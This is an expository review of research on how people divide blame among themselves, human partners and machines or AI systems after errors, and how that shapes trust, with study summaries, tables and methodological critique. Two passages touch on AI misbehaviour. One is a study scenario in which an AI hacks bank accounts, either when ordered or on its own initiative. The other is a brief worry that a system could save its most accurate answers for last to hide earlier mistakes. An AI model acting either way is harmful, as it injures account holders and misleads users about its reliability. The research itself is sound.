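The lesson of the X-ray experiment probably applies to chatbots better than any fixed penalty for machines does. People may compare a chatbot that drafts a contract with a lawyer, a friend who once studied law or their own first attempt, and how bad its errors seem will depend on the comparison. How human a system seems could also matter. Dreyfuss and Raux found that presenting an AI more like a chatbot made people more likely to give it every task. A good experiment with language models would therefore fix the human comparison in advance,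 use identical wrong answers, and vary whether the assistant remembers corrections from one session to the next.

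## How blame is divided among self, partner and circumstances

In most of the experiments described so far, everyone could see who had made the error. In joint work, the cause of an error is often less clear. If two people carrying a wardrobe downstairs scrape the wall, one may have turned too early, the other may have let go for a moment, or the staircase may be too narrow. The scrape looks the same in each case, so the two carriers may honestly disagree about the cause.

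Two biases can lead each carrier to blame the other. *Self-serving bias* is the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame other people or circumstances for failure. *Correspondence bias* is the habit, mentioned earlier, of attributing people's behaviour to personality and neglecting the situation. With self-serving bias alone, a carrier might blame the staircase. But if he also attributes his partner's stumble to clumsiness and ignores the stairs, he will mostly blame her.

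The carriers also have different information. One knows that he slowed down because his hands were slipping, but he knows only that his partner pulled. *Who Is to Blame?*, a study of virtual agents, cites a suggestion by Jones and Nisbett that people attribute their own actions to external causes and other people's to internal ones. Some of what looks like vanity may therefore come from not knowing what difficulties the partner faced.

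A neighbour watching from the landing has no self-serving reason to favour either carrier. She may still overlook the staircase's role in the error because she is watching the people. Outsiders' views matter because managers, insurers and courts usually judge errors they had no part in.

People can show both biases towards machines. Hsiung, León and colleagues (2023), in *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*, describe a computer game in which a player and a machine steered a ball together. Players blamed the machine when they lost and took the credit when they won. The paper also cites Muir's argument that people attribute a machine's unpredictable behaviour to the machine even when an unstable environment is the main cause. Blaming a machine is also easier than blaming a colleague, who may be hurt or answer back.

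### An interrupted lift

Hsiung and colleagues looked for both biases in pairs of people, to prepare for similar studies with robots. Each pair of students, who had never met, lifted a box from the floor to a table and back four times. The box held three bricks and a cup of water, and the pair had to be quick without spilling the water. The best pair would win a $30 gift card.

For 30 of the 55 students, a warning tone sounded for four seconds during the second and fourth lifts, and they had to hold the box still until it stopped. They knew a tone was possible, but not whether or when it would sound. Afterwards, the researchers told every pair that it had not done well enough to win, regardless of how it had actually performed. They then asked the students how much they blamed themselves, their partner and the tone.

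| Average rating | No tone | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for self (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Blame for partner (1 to 7) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Blame for the tone (1 to 7) | – | 3.1 |
| Trust in partner before the task (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Trust in partner after the task (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The researchers had expected students to blame their partner most, but neither group did. Students who heard no tone blamed themselves more than their partner, which is the opposite of self-serving bias. Those who heard the tone divided the blame roughly evenly. All the blame scores were below the middle of the scale, so on average students did not think anyone was much to blame.

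The tone appears to have increased blame for the partner by a full point, but this is doubtful. The score combines two questions, and the paper's averages for those questions give a combined score of about 2.2 without the tone and 2.5 with it.

Trust in the partner rose significantly only among students who heard the tone. This is weak evidence that the tone raised trust, because the two groups' final trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). However, students who heard the tone rated their partners as more competent and more reasonable, and their trust was higher in a regression that took blame into account. The interruption therefore did not visibly reduce trust and may have increased it.

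Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the harder task created solidarity, and that students gained confidence from seeing how their partner responded. The second idea fits the earlier reasoning about task difficulty, since someone who stops at once and holds a cup of water steady gives better evidence of skill than someone who completes an uneventful lift.

How much students blamed their partner did not predict how much they trusted that partner afterwards. One reason may be that the failure was invented, so partners need not have done anything wrong. The students also lost only the chance of a prize, and they had just worked face to face, which can weaken self-serving bias. A team that has dropped a patient might divide the blame very differently. The experiment also does not show how people would react to a robot partner.

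### Robots that act on their own

When a machine behaves oddly, people may blame one another. Hsiung and colleagues mention observations of a hospital delivery robot, where nurses who could not explain its behaviour blamed co-workers for disturbing it.

Whether people blame the robot itself depends partly on how independent it seems. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports that, in a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, people gave more blame and more credit to a robot that behaved autonomously than to one that did not, even when the autonomous behaviour did not contribute directly to the task. Kim and Hinds also varied transparency, meaning whether the robot explained its behaviour. When it did, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot less. This helps explain the hospital observations, since a nurse who knows that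 the robot stopped for a blocked corridor has no reason to suspect a colleague.

Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, describe a similar result by Furlough and colleagues. People blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the environment, and they blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed a human. But Stedtler and Leventi also cite an experiment in which people assigned more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency.

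It is also unclear whether people blame machines more than humans for the same mistake. Participants in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* blamed machine drivers more than human ones. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine.

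Blaming one party more does not always mean blaming another less. In the last of the three studies by Meier and colleagues, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. But in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024), students judged automation failures as outsiders, and the responsibility they gave to operators, developers and the AI added up to more than 100 per cent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* found that adding a negligent developer to a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts lowered people's ratings of the human user but barely changed their ratings of the AI.

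People may not feel less responsible when their partner is a machine rather than a person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people make joint decisions about dividing money, either with another person or with a machine. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt.

### What users and onlookers think the user contributed

To tell whether people misjudge someone's responsibility, researchers need a standard to compare the judgements with. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, use a measure based on information theory. It covers causal responsibility, which they define as the human's own share in producing the outcome, and leaves open whether anyone deserves blame. For a person who makes yes-or-no decisions with the help of an automated alert, the formula is

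responsibility = H(action | alert) ÷ H(action).

H(action) is the *entropy* of the person's choices, or how uncertain you would be about their next choice if you knew nothing else. H(action | alert) is the uncertainty that remains once you know what the alert indicated. The person's responsibility is 0 per cent if they always follow the alert, because no uncertainty remains, and 100 per cent if their choices have nothing to do with it.

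Suppose that an inspector rejects half of all items and the alert flags half of them. Without knowing the alert, your uncertainty about her next choice is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If she follows the alert nine times in ten, the uncertainty that remains is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so her responsibility is 47 per cent. If she follows it 99 times in 100, her responsibility falls to 8 per cent.

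The measure shows how independent a person is of the alert, not how good their decisions are. An inspector who ignored the alert and pressed buttons at random would score 100 per cent.

In Douer and Meyer's experiment, 30 engineering students played factory inspectors while another 30 sat behind them and watched. Inspectors judged from the height of a rectangle whether each item was defective, and an alert system also classified the item. Each inspector judged 100 items with a weak alert and 100 with an accurate one. The weak alert caught 69 per cent of defects and wrongly flagged 31 per cent of sound items, which made it about as good as an unaided inspector. The accurate alert caught 87 per cent and wrongly flagged 13 per cent.

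| | Weak alert | Accurate alert |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility an ideal user would take | 69% | 12% |
| Responsibility inspectors took | 81% | 49% |
| Inspectors' rating of their own responsibility (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Onlookers' rating of the inspectors' responsibility (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Inspectors overruled the accurate alert much more than they should have. Even so, both they and the onlookers recognised that the inspectors contributed less when they used it. In earlier experiments with the same measure, users also judged their own contribution quite accurately (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019).

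Onlookers saw less of a difference between the two alerts than inspectors did, and they underestimated how much more the inspectors had relied on the accurate one. Douer and Meyer relate this to correspondence bias, in which people overlook the situation behind someone's behavior, here the quality of the alert. A simpler reason may be that when an inspector and an alert agree, an onlooker cannot see whether the inspector followed the alert or would have reached the same verdict alone.

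The inspectors may have shown a self-serving bias. They rated their own ability to spot defects at 4.3 out of 7 and the weak alert's at about 3.7, although the researchers had made the two equal. When onlookers saw the weak alert first, they rated it about as highly as the inspector. Douer and Meyer conclude that inspectors blamed bad outcomes on the alert more than on their own limits. However, the questions were about ability and reliance, not about who had caused any particular error. Inspectors also had an alert throughout, so they had to guess how well they would have done without one.

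Douer and Meyer report that when they applied their measure to a factory control room, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that the public blames such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. An operator who expects such blame has a reason to overrule a good alarm too often, since rightly trusting it will not protect her when it fails.

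### When an AI checks an expert

Patients and clients differ from other outsiders because they depend on the expert's work and usually cannot check it. Increasingly, an AI system checks it for them. If the AI catches a mistake, one might expect the client to trust the expert less and the AI more.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student planning a course schedule with a human advisor. In half of the versions, the student's selection included an invalid course and the advisor did not notice at first. Some advisors then found the problem by checking a rule book. Others asked an AI assistant to check the selection, or had an AI assistant that monitored the conversation and flagged the problem without being asked. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

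| Willingness to use the advisor again (1 to 7) | No error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| AI that the advisor asked | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI that checked automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The error lowered trust in the advisor on every measure, including integrity and benevolence, although missing an invalid course is little evidence of dishonesty or ill will. Willingness to return appeared to drop less when an AI was involved, especially an automatic one, but the drop did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. The study had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it could have missed a smaller one.

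Trust in the AI did not change significantly, even though the AI had just caught a mistake. Trust in the advisor and AI as a team fell on two of three questions.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), from the same group, repeated the design in a medical setting. They showed 166 people a video of an ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician either made no errors or made two, such as losing sight of the vein. The technician then corrected any errors with help from a reference book, an AI that the technician asked, or an automatic AI. The scan always succeeded.

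In the two studies combined, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. General trust, for example, averaged 68 out of 100 after errors and 79 without them. Among people who had seen an AI at work, errors significantly lowered trust in the expert but not in the AI or the team. The researchers did not test whether the effect on the expert was larger than the effect on the AI, and finding a significant effect for one but not the other does not establish a difference. In the ultrasound study, the AI's average ratings were slightly, but not significantly, higher when it had caught errors.

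Kim and colleagues suggest that people continue to hold the human expert responsible even when an AI corrects the outcome. But in the first study they inferred this from the trust ratings, without asking participants whom they held responsible. Participants may simply have learned that this advisor misses things and expected more mistakes. The researchers also did not ask the "students" whether they blamed themselves, although the invalid course was in the student's own selection.

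In both studies, the AI was also right whenever it intervened, so they compared a human failure with a machine success. Failures generally change trust more than successes do. A fairer test would include cases in which the AI makes the mistake and the expert catches it. If people then lost trust in the AI and gave the expert little extra credit, this would suggest that the pattern depends more on which partner failed than on which one was human.

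In the medical study, people rated the technician's expertise higher when the AI checked automatically (5.7 out of 7) than when the technician asked it (5.0) or used a book (4.6). The advising study showed no such difference. In their comments, some people took asking the AI as a sign of inexperience, while others thought it conscientious. Correspondence bias is one possible explanation for the medical ratings. People may infer what the technician is like from the choice to open a book or ask for help. They can infer less from an automatic check because it happens whatever the technician does.

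### Cause, blame and trust

Someone can cause an error without deserving blame for it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, people read stories in which a human and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then gave separate ratings, from 0 to 100, for how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

| Who did the hacking | Cause | Blame |
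|---|---|---|
| An AI, after a human told it to hack | 62 | 47 |
| An AI, after a human told it only to make money | 80 | 74 |
| A human, after an AI told them to hack | 84 | 87 |
| A human, after an AI told them only to make money | 93 | 94 |

The AI that followed an order to hack got noticeably less blame than its part in causing the losses would suggest, but the human who followed the same order did not. The researchers compared the human with the AI and did not test this gap between cause and blame, but their explanation would account for it. They suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an order, which in Weiner's terms makes the AI's act less controllable. When the AI itself chose to commit the crime, its blame rose to 74.

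The study did not measure trust, but the first row shows why trust differs from blame. Readers gave an AI that robs banks on request only moderate blame, yet no bank should give it access to customers' accounts. People assign blame by judging whether someone could and should have acted differently, but their trust depends on what they expect that person to do next. They may also blame a surgeon for oversleeping and still trust her to operate.

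There is some evidence that people can judge an AI's responsibility separately from its trustworthiness. Schoenherr and Thomson found that outsiders seemed to use different cues to judge who was responsible for a failure and who was trustworthy. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, ratings of its responsibility rose from 2.0 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, but trust in it also rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.7. However, this study measured responsibility for a decision, which is not the same as blame for an error. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports the more familiar pattern, in which the agents that people trusted more were also blamed less.

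Weiner's theory predicts that people can lose trust in a partner whom they barely blame, as in the earlier example of the colleague who is hard of hearing, but none of these studies shows this directly. In the box-lifting experiment, students put little blame on their partner and did not lose trust, perhaps because they had no reason to expect their partner to do badly next time.

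## How outcomes, timing and faulty memory distort the judgement

Someone who works with an AI assistant for a month will miss some of its errors, forget others and perhaps remember one of its mistakes as their own. They can look for causes only of the errors they remember as the assistant's, so they can misjudge how much to trust it even if they reason about those causes correctly.

### Errors people miss

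People may overlook even a blatant error. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments, each with 150 people, who made ten decisions with advice from a supposed AI, a conventional computer program or an experienced colleague. One piece of advice was plainly wrong. In the first experiment, it was to grant a full loan to someone with no job and large debts, and 19 people followed it exactly. In the other two, which used simulated X-rays and containers at a chemical plant, 32 and 26 people did the same. The researchers could not tell whether these people had missed the error or trusted the adviser too much, so they excluded them from the analysis.

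A gradual decline is harder to spot than a single blunder. Suppose a robot's success rate drops from 90 to 80 per cent. Someone who watches 20 tasks should expect two errors at the old rate and four at the new one. But by chance, the robot will make four or more errors in 13 per cent of such runs at the old rate, and two or fewer in 21 per cent at the new one. Even an observer who counts perfectly will often be wrong about whether anything has changed. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, also found that people did not notice such changes in the way the probabilities would predict.

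### Judging an error by its outcome

Yang and colleagues give an example of two patients with the same symptom. A program wrongly concludes that both have a very low risk of colon cancer and need no further examination. One insists on an examination anyway, and doctors find cancerous growths and remove them in time. The other cannot afford one and later learns that he has cancer. The program made the same error twice, but the second patient will probably think much worse of it. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by its outcome instead of its quality.

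In Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment, people sometimes chose the right picture and then received a wrong recommendation from an automated aid. Trust fell by 5.0 points on average if they switched to the wrong answer, but by only 3.7 if they kept their own (p = 0.01). The researchers conclude that people partly forgive an aid's error if it does not harm the final result.

However, the two situations differ in more than their outcome. People who kept their own answer had already rejected the advice, so they may have been less surprised to learn that it was wrong than people who switched to the aid's answer and did worse as a result. A cleaner test would have everyone follow the same bad advice and randomly vary whether it did any harm.

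Yang and colleagues also expected good outcomes to increase the credit people gave to correct advice. When people's first answer was wrong, correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points if they took it and 1.6 if they ignored it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.29). The researchers suggest self-serving bias as a reason, since people may have protected their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for correcting their mistake. But the researchers didn't ask participants whom they credited, and this explanation may not be needed. The aid was right in both cases, and people learned this whether or not they took its advice, so an unbiased person's trust would rise equally in both.

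Bad outcomes can also affect what people do next. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people made predictions with the help of an AI that was better than they were on average. Seeing the results generally raised their trust over time. But an exploratory analysis found that when people trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust dropped on the next task and their own predictions got worse.

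An outcome is sometimes good evidence about a decision, and in those cases it is not a bias to take it into account. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) sent 82 people on a virtual military mission with a robot that left the agreed route, with a result either better or worse than the original plan would have given. The outcome had a similar effect on trust whether or not the robot had explained itself. If the robot chose its route well but had bad luck, people should not hold the result against it. But if they cannot see how it chose, a bad result is one of the few clues they have about its judgement.

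### Errors at the beginning and errors at the end

How much an error reduces trust may also depend on when it happens. Psychologists call it a *primacy effect* when early events influence a judgement most, and a *recency effect* when the latest ones do.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people check an AI's labels on 14 images. Some played military operators, and others played moderators protecting teenagers on social media. After each image, they learned whether the AI had been right. The AI made at most one mistake, which was always to flag something harmless. Another group had rated these mistakes beforehand as severe or minor. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

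| Position of the error | Trust after a severe error | Trust after a minor error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, while the timing of a minor error made almost no difference. One participant wrote that the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". (The bottom row gives an idea of how much these averages vary for other reasons. Neither of its groups saw an error, but they still differ by 0.14.)

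The evidence for a recency effect is weaker than it appears in the table. The effect of timing depended significantly on severity in the full analysis (p = 0.005), but not after the researchers removed the people who had seen no error (p = 0.08). The most direct test would compare a severe error on the last image with one on the first, but Freel and colleagues do not list this comparison among the significant differences.

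They also conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting. There, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error. On social media it was 0.55 points lower, which was not significant. But the researchers found no significant difference when they tested the two settings against each other. Each combination of setting, severity and timing had only about 23 people.

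A study of a robot arm gives clearer evidence. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of the arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The arm brought all the parts in two videos, some in two and none in two. Everyone saw the same videos, but in one of three orders. They rated the robot's competence after each video, played a short memory game as a distraction, and then rated the robot overall. All ratings were on seven-point scales.

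| When the robot failed | Competence, average of the six ratings | Competence, rated at the end | Trust, rated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| In the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.65 |
| At the end | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.59 |

People who saw the failures last gave much lower final ratings, although their ratings along the way were about the same as everyone else's. Failures at the start lowered ratings no more than failures in the middle, so there was no sign of a primacy effect.

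Lower trust may be partly sensible here, because a robot that works and then fails twice may have developed a fault. If it has, its latest attempts are the best guide to its next one. But a possible fault does not justify the lower competence ratings, because participants were asked whether the robot "was competent at completing its tasks", and it had completed the same tasks in every group.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Freel and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which a robot's severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes experienced users whose system made most of its errors early and then improved. Eleven of 27 said they did not trust it at all. One said they had noticed the improvement but by then distrusted the system's outputs. Five even said their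 trust had fallen over time.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot's success raised trust more if it came early, which the paper describes as a primacy effect. But larger early changes do not mean that early events have more influence on the final level of trust. With the running totals described earlier, for example, someone who starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then sees four successes and two failures, ends with totals of five and three whatever order the events came in.

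| | Failures first | Failures last |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reliability at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Just before the first failure | 50% | 83% |
| Just after the first failure | 33% | 71% |
| At the end | 63% | 63% |

The first failure lowers the estimate by 17 points if it comes at the start and by 12 if it comes after four successes, because the observer has less other evidence at the start. But both observers finish with the same estimate. The robot in the 2018 study could therefore have had a larger effect early on even if no one gave too much weight to first impressions.

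The order of events sometimes makes no difference to trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* reports that trust was much the same whether an aid's reliability rose or fell (p = 0.82). In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that bathes people dropped when it first made errors, then almost recovered although the errors continued. The researchers do not know why, but people may have got used to the errors or found that they did little harm.

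Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether people were free to stop using the system. Participants who watch six videos have to see the later successes, which can make up for a bad start. A user who gives up on a system after its first errors never sees it improve, or pays little attention when it does. Early failures may therefore do lasting damage even if people's memory favours recent events. In the experiments that found recency effects, participants also gave their ratings within minutes of the last error, and nobody has checked whether the effect lasts a week.

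Order affects judgements of people too, but not always in the same direction. Luebbers and colleagues describe a study in which viewers rated an ultimate Frisbee player's ability from a video. Those who gave one rating at the end put more weight on the skills they had seen first, but those who rated each skill in turn did not. In a study of imaginary hotel stays, bad experiences counted more when they came late, and good experiences counted more when they came early.

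If recency effects are real, designers could use them. Luebbers and colleagues suggest that a robot could continue working for a while after a failure so that the interaction ends well, or make its likely failures more prominent if people trust it too much. Freel and colleagues worry that a system could save its most accurate answers for last to cover up earlier mistakes, though they did not test whether this would work.

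### Estimates of how often a partner errs

People often have to estimate a partner's reliability from memory. In the three experiments by Rieger and colleagues, the adviser was right either nine times in ten or every time. Afterwards, participants estimated its reliability at about 85 per cent in the loan task, 77 per cent in the X-ray task and 75 per cent in the chemical plant task, even though the researchers had told them at the start that it was more than 90 per cent reliable.

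*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people underestimate imperfect aids because they expect machines to be perfect and so make too much of each error. The loan task does not fit this explanation well. People gave similar estimates for the AI, the conventional program and the human colleague. Those who had seen no errors put the adviser's reliability at only 86 per cent, compared with 83 per cent among those who had seen one, so they underestimated it by more.

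Doubt is a more likely reason than bad memory. Participants apparently got no feedback on the ten decisions, so they could not know that an adviser was flawless and may have suspected errors where there were none. Papenmeier's participants similarly marked down perfectly labelled sentences because some were ambiguous.

People can also overestimate a machine's accuracy. Dietvorst's participants still expected too much of the statistical model after seeing how far off its forecasts were, and Papenmeier's overestimated the accuracy of labels whose errors were impossible to spot. Neither study found a general tendency to exaggerate how often machines fail. Whether people overestimate or underestimate a machine seems to depend on what they expected beforehand and which errors they could detect.

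In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people who estimated that a face-matching algorithm was more accurate also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.61). The trust may have come first, because people who already trust a machine may remember its record as better than it was.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of memory. To do that, researchers would have to show people whether each answer was right, check that they had noticed the errors, and then ask them to estimate the error rate immediately and again some days later.

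### Whether surprising errors stick in the memory

People who expect a machine to be almost perfect should find its errors surprising. If surprising events are easier to remember, these people will later remember the machine's record as worse than it was. The perfect automation schema would then reduce trust in a second way, but general research on memory only partly supports this idea.

*Unexpected words that become your best memories* describes an experiment in which people read sentences that ended in an expected or an unexpected word. They recognised unexpected words well only if the sentence had led them to expect a particular different word. If the sentence could have ended in many ways, they remembered unexpected words worst. When a sentence strongly suggested one ending, they remembered the expected word as well as an unexpected one. By analogy, someone with very high expectations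 of a machine might remember its errors well, but might remember its successes equally well, in which case their memory of its record would not be skewed.

*Hippocampal mismatch signals are based on episodic memories and not schematic knowledge* tested memory for actions in short films. In three experiments, people did not recall unusual actions significantly better or worse than typical ones, but they remembered most actions of both kinds, which left little room for a difference.

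A related effect called *hypercorrection* has better support. According to *Knowledge Is Power*, people are more likely to remember a correction if they were very confident in their wrong answer. The effect concerns people's own errors, but a user who confidently passes on a chatbot's false claim and then has to retract it might remember the incident for similar reasons.

People may also remember a surprising action without letting it change their overall impression. *Judging Robot Ability* (2024) reports that people's implicit impressions of a robot, which researchers measure indirectly, reflected unexpected behaviour only when it was moderately common. When asked directly, people who had formed a strong first impression gave too much weight to signs of competence, which is the opposite of dwelling on errors.

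It is plausible that people remember a machine's errors especially well when their expectations are strong, but these studies do not establish it. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the same list of right and wrong answers, telling some people that the source was nearly perfect and others that it was mediocre, and asking them a week later which answers had been wrong.

### Remembering who did what

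Someone may remember an error perfectly but forget who made it. This failure of *source memory*, the memory of where something came from, matters most when partners' work ends up in a single product, such as a report that a person and a chatbot have written together.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people for five ideas on each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. People then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so some solutions were entirely their own, some were made entirely with the chatbot and some were mixed. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and were asked whether they had used AI for the idea and for the sentence.

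| How people produced the solution | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92% | 92% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 38% | 79% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64% | 80% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79% | 89% |

People mostly remembered AI ideas as their own if they had put them into their own words, and they identified the source of these ideas less often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

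The method may overstate how hard it normally is to remember whose idea was whose. In the second session, people saw only the sentence, not the original keywords. Many said they had looked for clues in the writing style, and someone who recognises their own style may assume the idea was theirs too. That would explain why people had the most trouble with the mixed solutions. But people who reread an old document often see only the finished text too.

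Zindulka and colleagues measured how well people remembered the source of ideas and sentences, not whom they blamed for errors. They point out that someone could discover an AI's mistake, remember it as their own and lose confidence in their expertise, but they did not test this. If this happens, the person's trust in the AI would also not fall as it should, and they might go on relying on it too much.

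Blame could also shift the other way. When people could not remember where a sentence came from, they guessed AI about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for ideas. An AI might therefore be blamed for a person's clumsy sentence but not for its own bad idea. People may also guess differently when the work contains errors, since they have a motive to remember a good idea as their own and a bad one as the AI's. An experiment could test this by planting mistakes in both partners' work and asking people a week later who had made them.

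### What frequent ratings and error logs can correct

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by measuring trust during a task instead of only at the end. Luebbers and colleagues recommend averaging several ratings, because their six ratings came out about the same in every order. They also describe work by Desai and colleagues, who asked people about their trust at regular intervals. Trust fell steeply when a robot became less reliable and recovered slowly, which a single questionnaire at the end would not have shown.

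But the people who rated the robot after every video still gave it a lower final rating if they had seen it fail last. Frequent ratings gave the researchers a better average but did not correct the participants' final impression, which may determine whether someone uses the robot again. Each rating along the way covered only one video, so their average would not depend on the order of the videos as long as people judged each one separately.

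Frequent measurement does not remove outcome bias either. Yang and colleagues asked about trust after every trial and still found that errors reduced trust more when the final answer was wrong. Such frequent questions may also bore people or draw their attention to errors they would otherwise have ignored. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes a less intrusive method, in which 65 people directing a robot arm in a simulated space station could move a trust slider whenever they liked. In a survey afterwards, they said they had based their ratings on the robot's performance or on the outcome of the task.

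Freel and colleagues propose tamper-proof, chronological records that would let users check how often a system had erred and when. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a writing tool that keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, so that nobody has to remember who wrote what. Neither group tested whether such records improve trust or stop people from blaming the wrong partner.

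A log can include only detected errors, and it may not include their causes. Users also have to decide how much each error matters. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that people trusted a target-recognition system more if they knew its false-alarm rate, but trusted it no more when that rate was low than when it was high. This may have been reasonable, since the researchers had kept the system's overall reliability the same. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues is more discouraging. It gave people a summary of the tool's successes and failures, but their bids still changed far less than the tool's record did.

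## Apologies, denials and claims about who was at fault

A partner that makes an error may apologise, deny that it was at fault or blame something else. Each response is an attempt to change the cause that people assign to the error, and each has a drawback. A courier who leaves a parcel at the wrong house can admit that he misread the number and promise to check next time, which suggests that he will improve but removes any doubt that he made the mistake. If he instead blames an overgrown hedge for hiding the number, he protects his reputation for competence, but the customer may suspect an excuse and has no promise of more care.

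### The costs of admitting fault and of denying it

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) define an apology as a statement that acknowledges both responsibility and regret for a breach of trust, and a denial as a statement that the allegation is untrue. They note that earlier research on people had mixed results about which works better. In some experiments, victims thought better of a wrongdoer who apologised, while in others, viewers thought a politician accused of misconduct was more honest if he denied it.

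A calculation with made-up numbers shows how both results are possible. Suppose you are thinking of hiring an accountant, and a former client accuses her of filing a false tax return. You think there is a 60 per cent chance that she did, and you assume that if she didn't, she never will. If she apologises, your estimate rises to 100 per cent, but a repeat becomes less likely. If she denies it, you partly believe her and your estimate falls to 45 per cent, but if she is guilty, a repeat is as likely as before.

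| Her response | Chance of another false return if the cause was lack of skill | Chance if the cause was dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% × 40% = 24% | 60% × 80% = 48% |
| Apology | 100% × 15% = 15% | 100% × 70% = 70% |
| Denial | 45% × 40% = 18% | 45% × 80% = 36% |

The apology works better than the denial after an accusation of incompetence, because people can learn tax rules, but worse after an accusation of dishonesty, because few people expect a cheat to reform. But if you saw her file the false return yourself, the first number is 100 per cent whatever she says. A denial then leaves the risk at 40 or 80 per cent, and an apology is better in both cases. Users often see a machine's errors for themselves, so denial is less useful for a machine.

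Kim and colleagues base their distinction between skill and honesty on a theory of how people judge one another. People think a skilled person can sometimes do badly, so they learn little about someone's skill from one failure. But they think an honest person never acts dishonestly, so they learn a lot about someone's honesty from one dishonest act. In the paper's example, people see a batter who hits one home run as a home-run hitter even if he strikes out afterwards, and they see someone who embezzles once as an embezzler.

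What this theory says about skill may not apply as well to machines. Wrong recommendations from Yang and colleagues' automated aid lowered trust more than correct ones raised it. If people see a machine's failure as strong evidence that it is incompetent, an apology that confirms the failure would lower trust in a machine more than in a person.

### Job candidates accused of filing a bad tax return

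Kim and colleagues tested their theory in two experiments. Zhang (2021) describes their set-up in *Sorry, It Was My Fault*. Participants played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a recorded interview. The candidate was accused of incompetence or dishonesty in earlier work and responded with an apology or a denial. Participants trusted the candidate more after an apology if the accusation was of incompetence (a *competence violation*), and more after a denial if it was of dishonesty (an *integrity violation*).

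An apology also worked better when later evidence pointed to guilt, and a denial when it pointed to innocence. The benefit of a denial therefore depends on people being unsure whether the accusation is true.

A follow-up, *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006), compared candidates who apologised and accepted all of the blame with candidates who apologised but put some of it on circumstances. After a competence violation, the 189 student participants placed more trust in candidates who accepted all of the blame, but after an integrity violation they placed more trust in those who partly blamed circumstances. The second result is surprising, because people have most reason to doubt an excuse from someone they think is dishonest. Kim and colleagues suggest that a finding of dishonesty does so much damage that even a doubtful excuse may be worth making.

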